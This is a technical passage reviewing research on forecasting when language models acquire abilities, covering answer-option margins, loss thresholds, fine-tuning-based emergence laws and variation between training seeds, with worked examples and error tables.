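In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) define the margin as a difference in probability instead. The two margins always have the same sign on a single question, but the average difference in probability can be positive even when the model gets most questions wrong. If one question has a margin of +0.6 and three others have margins of −0.05 each, the average is +0.11, but the model gets only one of the four right.

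A different wrong option may also become the strongest as models grow. Suppose the right option gains 1.2 nats for every tenfold increase in compute. Wrong option A starts 2 nats ahead of it and gains 0.2, while wrong option B starts 1 nat ahead and gains 1.0. The right option initially closes the gap with A by 1 nat per tenfold increase, so a forecaster would expect it to take the lead at 100 times the starting compute. But B overtakes A before then, and the right option passes B only at 100,000 times the starting compute.

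That result is sensitive to how fast B's log-likelihood rises. If B gained 0.9 nats instead of 1.0 for every tenfold increase in compute, the right option would overtake B at about 2,000 times the starting compute. The margin is a small difference between two rising quantities, so a small error in either trend can change the forecast greatly.

The right option's likelihood alone is not enough to track how close a model is to choosing the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, but for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. An evaluator can instead measure the margin between the right and wrong options at each checkpoint, as researchers have done for grammar and factual knowledge.

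### Forecasts that leave out the wrong options

Some forecasts do well without using the wrong options. Bhagia and colleagues predicted the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, from 16 smaller models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training the small models took about 1% of the compute used for the two targets. The researchers extrapolated the loss on the right option, measured per byte of text, and converted it into accuracy using an S-shaped curve fitted to the small models' scores. Their forecasts were within two points on four of eight benchmarks, and about four points off on average.

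They also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this raised the relative error from 0.7% to 20.2% on MMLU and from 2.5% to 10.5% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage. But it lowered the error on four of the eight benchmarks. On one of these, a set of science questions called OpenBookQA, the error fell from 7.8% to 0.2%.

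The method can work without the wrong options because the S-shaped curve already reflects their usual effect on accuracy in the small models, as long as the relationship between right and wrong options stays the same in larger ones. Accuracy must also have started improving in the small models, which ranked classification made possible. In the letter format, models with at most 1.3 billion parameters would probably all have scored near chance, so there would have been no rise to fit the curve to.

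Magnusson and colleagues found stronger evidence for plain likelihood, though for a different kind of forecast. They trained models on 25 mixtures of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and tested whether the small models could show which mixture would produce the most accurate model at the largest size. On five of ten benchmarks, the likelihood of the answers in small models predicted the best mixture better than accuracy, the right option's share of the probability, or its margin over the most likely wrong option.

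One of the successful measures was the total probability of all the options, which does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A good data mixture may make all sensible text more likely early on and lead to better answers later. Magnusson and colleagues also suggest that useful measures vary little between repeated runs and differ clearly between mixtures, whereas a small margin between right and wrong options may be mostly noise. But choosing a mixture only requires predicting how future models will rank, and total probability could do that without showing the size at which any of them will start to answer correctly.

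### The search for a law of wrong options

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed fitting a separate trend to each wrong option on each question, but said that it was unclear whether such trends could be extrapolated accurately. More recent work has found better ways to model the right option. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, borrowed a method from the design of exams for people, in which each test-taker has an ability and each question has a difficulty. Their law is

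P(right option) = σ(*d*(θ − *z*)), where θ = *a* ln *C* + *b*

Here σ is the S-shaped function used in the hinted forecasts, *C* is training compute and θ is the model's ability. The constant *z* is the question's difficulty, and *d* determines how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The constants *a* and *b* describe a series of models trained in the same way. A forecaster who knew all these constants could calculate the compute at which the right option's probability would reach 50% on each question.

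Truong and colleagues fitted the law to 37,682 questions and 6,612 checkpoints from Magnusson and colleagues' models. Once they had estimated the questions' constants, 50 questions per benchmark were enough to estimate a new model's ability. Their method ranked training mixtures at least as well as the standard methods on seven of the ten benchmarks. It found no usable trend on the other three, BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They attribute this to the questions being nearly equal in difficulty.

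The law cannot give advance warning on a new test, because its difficulties come from models that have already answered the same questions. It also leaves out the wrong options. Under the law, if *a* and *d* are positive, the right option's probability always rises with compute, but the law does not predict when a wrong option will overtake the right one. Truong and colleagues leave polytomous models, which can give each possible answer its own curve, to future work.

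The available evidence suggests that the way models distribute probability among the options may change irregularly with model size. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) measured how concentrated models' probabilities were, with lower values meaning more concentrated. For the Qwen-2.5 models on ARC, the value was 0.374 at 7 billion parameters, 0.071 at 32 billion and 0.335 at 72 billion. Extending the trend from the first two models would have given a badly wrong prediction for the third. The Qwen pattern was similar on three other benchmarks, but the larger of two Llama models had more concentrated probabilities on all four.

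The irregularity might come from differences in how developers trained the Qwen models, so models trained in the same way could still follow a law. Researchers could look for one in Magnusson and colleagues' models, which differ in size but share a training recipe. This would involve fitting a trend to the likelihood of every answer option using only the smaller models, predicting which questions would change from wrong to right at the largest size, and comparing those predictions with forecasts based on the right option alone.

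## Tests that stay at chance until a threshold

If a model gives every answer option about the same probability, a forecaster who tracks those probabilities has no trend to extrapolate. On some tests, models stay at chance over a wide range of sizes and then start to improve. Researchers have tried to predict the improvement from the model's loss on general text, from separate trends on easy and hard questions, and from the model's scores after extra training on the task.

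### The same loss for every model size

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. The three main models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, and each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and scored each on twelve benchmarks, half of them in Chinese.

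When the researchers plotted scores against loss, checkpoints of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model that had trained for a long time got about the same score as a large model that had barely started, if their losses were the same. When the researchers plotted scores against compute instead, the three sizes followed different curves on most of the tasks.

On four of the twelve benchmarks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token and then climbed, while on the other eight they rose from the start as the loss fell. The four were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a Chinese collection of exam questions. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens, all stayed close to chance on these four.

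On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option rose above chance at the same loss as accuracy did, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but it did not fall below 0.75, the score for giving every option equal probability, until about the loss at which accuracy left chance.

Du and colleagues also questioned the earlier finding that the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps on BIG-bench tasks. They suspected that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the score by the number of options. If they are right, guessing would score 0.25 on a two-option test and 0.16 on a five-option one, and only the largest model did better than guessing.

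The threshold does not seem to arise because small models cannot handle questions with lettered options. Scores on RACE, a reading test with a prompt format similar to MMLU's, improved from the start, and GSM8K has no options. Du and colleagues think the four tests are harder, but they did not test this, and it would not explain why such different tests share one threshold.

The scores on GSM8K may also have been less flat than they looked. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.975 on GSM8K, almost the same as on RACE, but −0.804 on MMLU. All three figures come from the same checkpoints, so the number of checkpoints above the threshold cannot explain the difference. Small but consistent gains near zero would produce the high correlation on GSM8K, and Hu and colleagues found such gains on other tasks by sampling many times.

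### Learning the threshold

In these experiments, the probability of the correct option gave no advance warning because it began to change when accuracy did. Pretraining loss is more promising because it falls smoothly and forecasters can extrapolate it a long way. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues predicted models' loss on one dataset from their loss on another, at up to roughly twenty times the training compute of the models used to fit the predictions.

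To turn a loss forecast into a warning, the forecaster has to know the threshold. Du and colleagues combined the threshold, η, with a scaling law for loss. With the number of training tokens fixed, the loss of a model with *N* parameters is

*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α

where *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large the model, and *N*₀ and α are fitted constants. The score leaves chance when *L*(*N*) reaches η, at a size of

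*N* = *N*₀ · (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α)

This size is sensitive to small errors in η. If *L*∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.3, a threshold of 2.1 instead of 2.2 requires a model 2.1 times larger. If *L*∞ is 1.9, the model must be 3.9 times larger, because the threshold is closer to the lowest loss any model can reach.

The loss curve doesn't show where the threshold is, so a forecaster can learn it only from a model that has already crossed it. That model can take fairly little compute to train. Du and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter run took 256 processors eight days, about a twentieth of the processor time of the 32-billion run. A developer who had finished the small run could have predicted the loss at which the large model would start to beat chance on MMLU. But the small model could already beat chance by then, so this method can predict when a larger model will gain a known ability but gives no warning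 of the ability's first appearance.

The threshold may not hold for the next model if the training data change. Du and colleagues warn that loss values from different text collections or tokenizers are not directly comparable. They checked the link between loss and score on two public model families, Pythia and LLaMA, but could not test the threshold on either. Pythia's largest model never beats chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not released its intermediate checkpoints.

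The later paper *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that another public model family, OpenLLaMA, rose above chance at a loss of 1.81 on MMLU and 1.98 on GSM8K. The 2.2 threshold would therefore have predicted both gains too early. The two thresholds also differ from each other by 0.17 nats, about the difference in loss between the LLaMA 2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, which trained on the same number of tokens.

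Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA by their loss on the same held-out web text. The older version rose above chance on MMLU at a loss of 2.23, and the newer one at 2.32. The newer version had different training data and a different tokenizer, and changing the tokenizer alone changes the loss per token. A forecaster would have to account for both differences before reusing a threshold from one model on another.

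The loss threshold may be more dependable within a single training recipe. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a small-scale check with transformers trained on an artificial recall problem. Larger models acquired each ability after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes acquired it at nearly the same loss. On one measure, the jump usually came at a loss of about 0.065, but the smallest model jumped at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. A second ability had a different threshold, slightly above 0.1. Random variation between runs also limits the precision. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that Pythia models of the same size that differ only in their random seed can gain an ability at different training steps.

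The order in which models learn tasks may carry over from one model to another better than any loss value. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares this order across 36 pairs of models. When a task counted as learned once the score passed 0.5, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.86. Some of this agreement may arise because a fixed threshold is harder for every model to reach on some tasks than on others. When the threshold was instead half of each model's own best score, the average fell to 0.53, and one pair's correlation was only 0.085. The order in which one model family learned tasks could therefore suggest which test score will rise next in another family, but not the loss or amount of compute at which it will rise.

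### Easy and hard questions

An average score can stay flat while performance on easy and hard questions changes in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty and compared the performance of 56 models on each group. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, in a U-shaped curve, while performance on easy questions rose, fell, and then improved steadily. These changes roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began to improve again, when the overall score rose sharply.

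An invented four-option test, half easy and half hard, shows how this works.

| Model | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| 3 | 32% | 18% | 25% |
| 4 | 45% | 21% | 33% |
| 5 (largest) | 65% | 29% | 47% |

The first three models' overall scores look like guessing. But model 2 scores below chance on hard questions, so it can't just be guessing. A learned preference for plausible but wrong options would explain this.

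If the pattern is real, something does change before the threshold, and forecasters can fit a curve to that change. Wu and Lo based a method called Slice-and-Sandwich on this pattern. It divides the questions by difficulty, fits a separate curve to each group using only models below the threshold, and extends the curves to predict where the jump will come and how well larger models will do.

Wu and Lo argue that forecasters who fit S-shaped curves to benchmark scores usually include models that have already passed the threshold, so they are predicting the rest of a rise in scores that has already begun. Snell and colleagues make much the same criticism of earlier work. The criticism is fair for the forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues and for Epoch AI's curves, but less fair for the work of Hu and colleagues, whose models all still scored near zero.

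Wu and Lo's forecast still used hindsight, because they picked the threshold by eye. A forecaster who has only models at chance cannot tell whether the largest is just below the threshold or a hundred times too small. Performance on the easy questions is also falling just before the jump, so the forecast succeeds only if the fitted curve reverses at about the right scale. A curve flexible enough to do that can also reverse where performance does not, and a turn with no sign in the smaller models is as hard to extrapolate as any other sharp bend.

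The paper's appendices include failed fits and tasks on which the pattern did not appear. To use the method for a real forecast, a forecaster would also need to sort the questions without the larger models' answers, which are what the forecast is meant to predict. Sorting them by the small models' answers can mislead, because if ten models guess at random, some questions will get more correct guesses than others, and the groups will seem to differ in difficulty when they do not. The split is also of little use on tests whose questions are all about equally hard. Truong and colleagues found that such tests provide little information about a model's ability at any level.

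A U-shaped curve can also appear because fewer training runs learn the task at some model sizes. Zhao and colleagues found this when they trained small models of increasing width to count. Average accuracy fell and then rose, but the runs that learned the task got steadily better as width increased. With only one model at each size, researchers cannot tell such a dip from a real decline in ability. U-shaped curves are not rare. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, in which most of the winning tasks had U-shaped curves once researchers tested still larger models.

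### Moving the jump by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues did without answer likelihood. They posed the problem in its hardest form, which is to predict, using only models that score about as well as chance on a task, the pretraining loss at which later models will start to improve. They described the score as a flat line that turns upward at a corner:

score = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

Here *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the floor, *A* is the slope after the corner, and *E* is the loss at the corner, which the forecaster wants to know.

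The method relies on fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on examples of one task. When Snell and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA checkpoints, scores still stayed at chance until the loss fell to a threshold, but that threshold was at a higher loss than before, so weaker models could do the task. More fine-tuning data raised the threshold further. At the same loss, models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters shifted by the same amount.

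A forecaster can therefore fine-tune small models on progressively less data, watch the corner move towards stronger models, and extend the trend to the point where there is almost no fine-tuning data left. Snell and colleagues call the fitted trend an emergence law:

*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^α + *C*

*D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *k*, α and *C* are fitted constants. For the forecast, *D* is the small number of solved examples in an ordinary test prompt.

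They tested the law on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). They fitted it using six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on subsets that often held only a few hundred examples. The true corners came from the 7-billion and 13-billion models, which did rise above chance on all four tests. A forecast counted as a success if it was within 0.1 nats of the true value, and all four were, with errors from 0.003 to 0.064.

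Snell and colleagues then removed the latest checkpoints one at a time to see how early they could have made the forecast. They defined the lead as the compute of the first model past the corner divided by the compute of the strongest model in the fit. The lead was 4.3 times on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

The researchers do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change already under way inside the model, or bring out an ability the model already has but doesn't use. The difference matters to anyone using the method as a warning, because in the second case the ability is already available to anyone willing to fine-tune the model. Increasing the number of solved examples in the prompt from none to five had no meaningful effect on MMLU, and neither did training a short prefix to place before the input. Updating the model's weights did,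 even when the update was very restricted.

### Where the emergence law failed

The errors below are in nats, and a forecast fails if its error is above 0.1.

| Latest checkpoints left out | MMLU | GSM8K | CoLA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.026 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.165 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.664 | 0.110 | 2.217 | 0.616 |
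| 4 | 2.308 | 0.044 | 1.039 | 0.581 |

The misses are often very large. The LLaMA 2 family, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, spans only 0.25 nats, so a forecast that is off by 0.6 or more is useless. On CommonsenseQA, removing a single checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985. The lead on GSM8K rests on the forecast made without the last four checkpoints. That forecast succeeded, but the one made with one more checkpoint narrowly failed, which Snell and colleagues attribute to noise. A forecaster at the time would not have known which of the two to believe.

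The method's own uncertainty estimates did not reliably identify the bad fits either. Snell and colleagues computed a 90% range for each forecast. For CommonsenseQA with one checkpoint missing, the range of errors ran from 0.86 to 1.8, which excludes zero. Even with every checkpoint included, the true corner lay outside the range on two of the four tests. On CoLA it came at a loss of 1.83, above the range's upper limit of 1.80, so the gain arrived earlier than the forecast allowed. For a safety warning, forecasting a gain too late is more dangerous than forecasting it too early.

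The choice of fine-tuning data also mattered a great deal. The researchers drew two random subsets of each size to average out noise. When they used only one subset of each size, the error on CommonsenseQA was either 0.035 or 1.557, depending on which they kept.

A tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous when the lead is short. In the LLaMA 2 family, a drop of 0.1 nats required a model 2.6 times larger, with 34 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. A forecast could count as a success while missing by more than the whole lead on CoLA or CommonsenseQA, though the errors on those two tests were much smaller. Snell and colleagues also chose four tests on which the larger models had already improved, so the experiment doesn't measure the false-alarm rate on tests that stay at chance.

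| Method | What the forecaster measures on weak models | What the forecaster must already know | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Du and colleagues) | Pretraining loss | The threshold, from a model that has crossed it | None for the first model to cross |
| Difficulty groups (Wu and Lo) | Performance on easy and hard questions | Which models lie below the threshold | Uncertain, because the fitted models can lie just below the threshold |
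| Emergence law (Snell and colleagues) | Scores after fine-tuning | Only the task and some worked examples of it | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their lead is far short of the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI claimed for GPT-4, although OpenAI was forecasting problems that its small models could already solve occasionally. They also made a forecast that they could not check against an outcome, for a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. LLaMA 2 models solve almost none of these problems, with success rates of 0.04% at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and 0.16% at 70 billion. Fine-tuning moved the corner on APPS too, and the fitted law predicts that the corner without fine-tuning is about 0.15 nats below the loss of the largest model.

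Using the LLaMA 2 scaling law, Snell and colleagues converted this into a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 billion to 500 billion. Another method of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider range of 225 billion to 830 billion. Checking the forecast would require a larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same proprietary data, which outsiders cannot build. Models from other families can't be used to check it, because a change of training data can move the threshold.

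## The same training repeated with different seeds

Even a larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same data might not settle the forecast for APPS, because two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with different abilities. Zhao and colleagues (ICML 2026) use this variation to explain sudden gains. They propose that each model either learns a skill or doesn't, and that the chance of learning it rises gradually with model size.

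### Adding longer numbers than in training

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, so a model had to learn a procedure that works on longer numbers than it had seen. To make this possible, they had the models write answers starting with the last digit and included markers showing each digit's position. They trained 200 models with different seeds at each size, varying the number of layers from 1 to 12 in one series and the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12 in another. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction.

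The smallest models all failed on 40-digit sums. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group (a bimodal distribution). The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size. The average accuracy rose more smoothly, and so did the share of runs that scored above 20%, which Zhao and colleagues counted as successes.

An invented task shows how the two trends fit together. Suppose that successful runs score 80% and failed runs score zero.

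| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score | Chance that a researcher with one run per size first sees a success here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | 0% | 19% |
| 4 | 54% | 43% | 80% | 41% |
| 8 | 85% | 68% | 80% | 30% |
| 16 | 96% | 77% | 80% | 5% |

Researchers who follow the same recipe but train only one model per size could report different thresholds, at size 2, 4 or 8. Each would see a jump from zero to 80%, although the share of successful runs never jumps. Using the same seed at every size, a common practice, does not help because one seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

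The split appeared abruptly in the addition experiment. The first highly successful runs had three layers in one series and two heads per layer in the other. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for learning the task, and they were well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. Training many small models could therefore reveal that a skill is learnable at a size where any single run would probably fail.

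Scores on problems like those in training do not show whether a model has this minimum capacity. In the counting experiment, training sequences had up to 30 numbers and test sequences had 60. Every one-layer model, regardless of width, was nearly perfect at length 30 and failed at length 60.

### The largest loss on any token

Exact match could have created the two groups by itself, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smooth counterpart. For each test answer, they took the loss on every token, given the correct tokens before it, and kept only the largest. They then averaged over the test answers:

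error = average over answers of max(−ln *p*₁, −ln *p*₂, …, −ln *p*ₙ)

A small change in any token's probability changes this error only slightly, even when a different token becomes the worst. The error is also closely related to exact match under greedy decoding. If the largest loss on an answer is below 0.69 nats, every correct token has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding produces the whole answer correctly.

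They used the largest loss because mistakes are rare, and averaging over the tokens would hide them. For example, suppose one model has a loss of 5 nats on a single token of a 40-token answer and almost none on the others, while another has a loss of 0.125 nats on every token. Both have an answer log-likelihood of −5 nats, so each would produce the answer in 0.7% of samples. Under greedy decoding, however, the first model, whose largest loss is 5 nats, almost certainly gets the sum wrong, while the second, whose largest loss is 0.125 nats, gets it right.

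The runs still fell into two groups under this metric at the sizes where accuracy was split, and they did so again when Zhao and colleagues used the smallest probability of any correct token. The choice of metric therefore cannot explain the split, and a forecaster who tracked these smooth quantities in one run would still not know which group the next run would fall into.

### Multiple-choice questions and grammar

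Training hundreds of large language models from scratch is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues simulated repeated runs. They replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones in trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They then continued training each whole model on mixtures of news articles and MMLU training questions. For the smaller model, they did this with 80 different sets of random weights per mixture.

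When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the smaller models scored near zero on MMLU. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at or above chance (25%). Above 20%, every run scored around chance or better. The larger model consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU data, and its runs split similarly with less. Zhao and colleagues report 80 runs per mixture for both model sizes in their main text, but 20 for the larger model in an appendix.

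A score near zero on a four-option test means the model failed to answer with a valid option. The runs therefore differed mainly in whether they learned the answer format, although the best runs also recovered some knowledge.

The loss on the MMLU answers was also split. For the smaller model at 10%, a dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak, gave a p-value below 0.001. The loss on the pretraining text had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so it gave no sign of the two groups. This is a problem for any fixed threshold in pretraining loss, such as the one Du and colleagues found for MMLU.

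At 5% MMLU data, most models had near-zero accuracy, but their losses still formed distinct clusters. An evaluator might use such clusters as an early sign that some runs are closer to learning the format. However, Zhao and colleagues analyzed only the final losses and did not test whether clusters at one mixture or size predict successes at the next.

In a third experiment, models turned English statements into questions, which requires moving the right auxiliary verb to the front. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb would get this wrong. The question examples in training fitted both rules, and Zhao and colleagues varied how many of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule.

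When 90% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, the scores of three-layer models clustered around 70% and few reached 100%, which suggests that most of these models applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero. The larger models were more consistent but did not all learn the same rule, so a developer who scaled up from three layers to six could see the score rise to 100% or fall to zero. Some runs learned the wrong rule even when all of the sentences favoured the correct one.

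### Forecasting the chance of success

If outcomes split this way, a forecaster has to predict both the chance that a run learns the skill and the score of a run that does. Zhao and colleagues recommend this approach, but they did not fit a trend to smaller models and test it on a larger one.

In the invented task, the log-odds of success, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) for a success share *q*, increase by the same amount with each doubling of size. A forecaster who knew that the shares were 5% and 20% at the two smallest sizes could extend the line to predict 54% at the next. In practice, the forecaster would have to estimate the shares from a limited number of runs. One success in 20 runs is compatible with a true share from about 0.1% to 25%, and at a true share of 5%, 20 runs would produce no successes about 36% of the time. Accurate estimates of small shares require hundreds of runs, as in the addition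 experiment.

The share of runs that succeed may also jump. In the grammar experiment, average accuracy over 80 seeds rose from near zero to about 80% when the proportion of sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10%. The first successes in the addition task also came abruptly, and all the smaller models failed, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Repeating small runs can reveal a skill before it becomes common, but it does not predict the model size at which the first success will occur.

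A forecast of this kind is also hard to check. If a developer trains one large model and the forecast gives it a 54% chance of learning a skill, neither outcome would show that the forecast was wrong. A fair test would need many skills or many runs, with a record of how often skills forecast at about 50% appeared.

### Probability jumps within a run

Repeated runs also show how likelihood changes while a model trains. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. They tested four simple abilities, each with a single prompt: copying a string, completing a word that appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people receives something. They counted an ability as learned when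 the correct token became the model's most probable next token.

Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, but all ten runs learned to at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* likewise reports a typical spread of 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds on hard tasks.

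In these runs, the probability of the right token stayed very small until the ability appeared, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a smooth metric and the answer was a single token, so neither all-or-nothing scoring nor answer length can explain the jump.

To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one before it. For each prompt, an attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights form its attention pattern. The researchers recorded one head's pattern in the later checkpoint and forced the same head in the earlier checkpoint to use it on the same prompt, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. After trying each head separately, they transferred the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together, which closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints in the right token's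 probability. For copying, these heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that found the text to copy, and the model needed both.

Choosing the heads by their effect on the same prompt guarantees some improvement, and the transplant cannot serve as a warning because it needs patterns from the later checkpoint. But the experiment suggests that the earlier checkpoint already had most of what the task required and was not far from acquiring the ability, even though it gave the right token a tiny probability.

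The probability may have risen earlier than the plots suggest. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps (about two billion tokens) apart, so a steady rise lasting 300 steps would look like a jump. Baherwani and colleagues also plotted probability instead of its logarithm, so a rise from 0.01% to 1% would be almost invisible. In a separate experiment, they trained new models with 160 million parameters and tested them every ten steps to compare when abilities appeared under different kinds of initial training, but they did not report how long the probability took to rise.

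The jumps came at different steps for different prompts, even within the copying task. For two copying prompts, the sets of 16 helpful heads in the largest models shared on average 23% of their combined heads, compared with about 5% for random sets. Because the jumps were spread out, an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the probability for any one prompt. The earliest jumps could give some warning of the rest, but an accuracy score would also detect those few early successes.

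### What small runs show about large ones

The models in these experiments had up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest were partly reset copies of finished models. The reset Qwen models were relearning, from a small amount of data, a format that the original models already knew. Baherwani and colleagues caution that their results concern elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

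Benchmark averages vary much less between seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs for each of the same five Pythia sizes, making ten seeds per size. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs, both of which had sudden spikes in training loss. But the models often disagreed on individual questions. Agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, this means giving the same answer about 62% of the time. Runs with similar averages can therefore differ greatly in what they have learned. All the models scored at chance on several harder tests, so those tests could not show whether the seeds would differ.

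Abilities that text demands constantly may also be less subject to luck. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied induction heads, the attention heads that let a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. They found that the number of training updates before these heads begin to form depends on the batch size *B* (the number of text passages per update) and the context size *C* (the number of tokens per passage):

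updates = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62)

For 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and the timing varied little across three seeds in six configurations. The formula applies only when the heads form, and they did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

Training data might explain part of the difference between these regular results and the split outcomes. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, argues that training becomes sensitive to chance when the data lack problems of intermediate difficulty. A model that sees one-step and three-step reasoning problems but no two-step problems may learn the three-step ones unpredictably, after long exposure. This fits the Qwen experiment, where adding MMLU data removed the split. If this holds generally, developers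 could make some abilities more predictable by filling gaps in the data, but they would have to know which gaps matter.

Chance can also decide outcomes in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) reports that some runs escaped a plateau and others stalled, even with identical code, data and settings. In one set of eight runs, six escaped. The stalled runs had learned to solve the easiest class of training problems before getting stuck.

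*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on larger models. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights. The standard deviation between seeds was at most about two points on any benchmark, and 0.6 points on MMLU. If half the runs had scored 20 points higher than the rest, it would have been about ten. These benchmark averages give little support to Zhao and colleagues, who cite the study as evidence that performance can vary substantially between large runs.

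However, the ten models had not yet reached the jump on MMLU. They averaged 25.9% after 210 billion tokens, barely above chance, so the small spread shows only that none of them could do the test yet. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the same mixture for longer, its MMLU accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answers both jumped at about 800 billion tokens. They trained only one such model, so the experiment cannot show whether models trained with other seeds would have jumped at the same time.

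## Lead time measured in training steps

Madaan and colleagues studied a single 13-billion-parameter run and could have missed an earlier, smaller change in the probabilities. Researchers have looked for such changes in small models, which are practical to test every hundred steps or so. Most of this work is recent and unreviewed. Three of the four main studies, on algorithmic tasks, facts and copying, are single-author preprints.

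### Likelihood and accuracy on eight tasks

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, by Jayadev Billa, follows six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters as each learns eight tasks at once. The tasks include sorting digits, reversing a sequence, addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after a division). Each task has three levels of difficulty, for a total of 144 combinations of model, task and level. Billa tested each combination on 1,000 questions at up to 256 checkpoints and counted it as learned once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints. The models learned 142 of the 144, the first at step 100 and the last at step 56,000.

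The smallest model learned to add two-digit numbers at step 5,700. Billa found that log-probability passes its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier, which would put the midpoint between steps 380 and 1,900, when the model still gets few or none of the sums right.

As with the five-digit sums earlier, much of the early gain comes from learning to answer in digits. The models read and write single characters from a vocabulary of 41, so the log-probability starts at about −3.7 nats per character. Answering only in digits raises it to −2.3, most of the way to the midpoint of −1.9.

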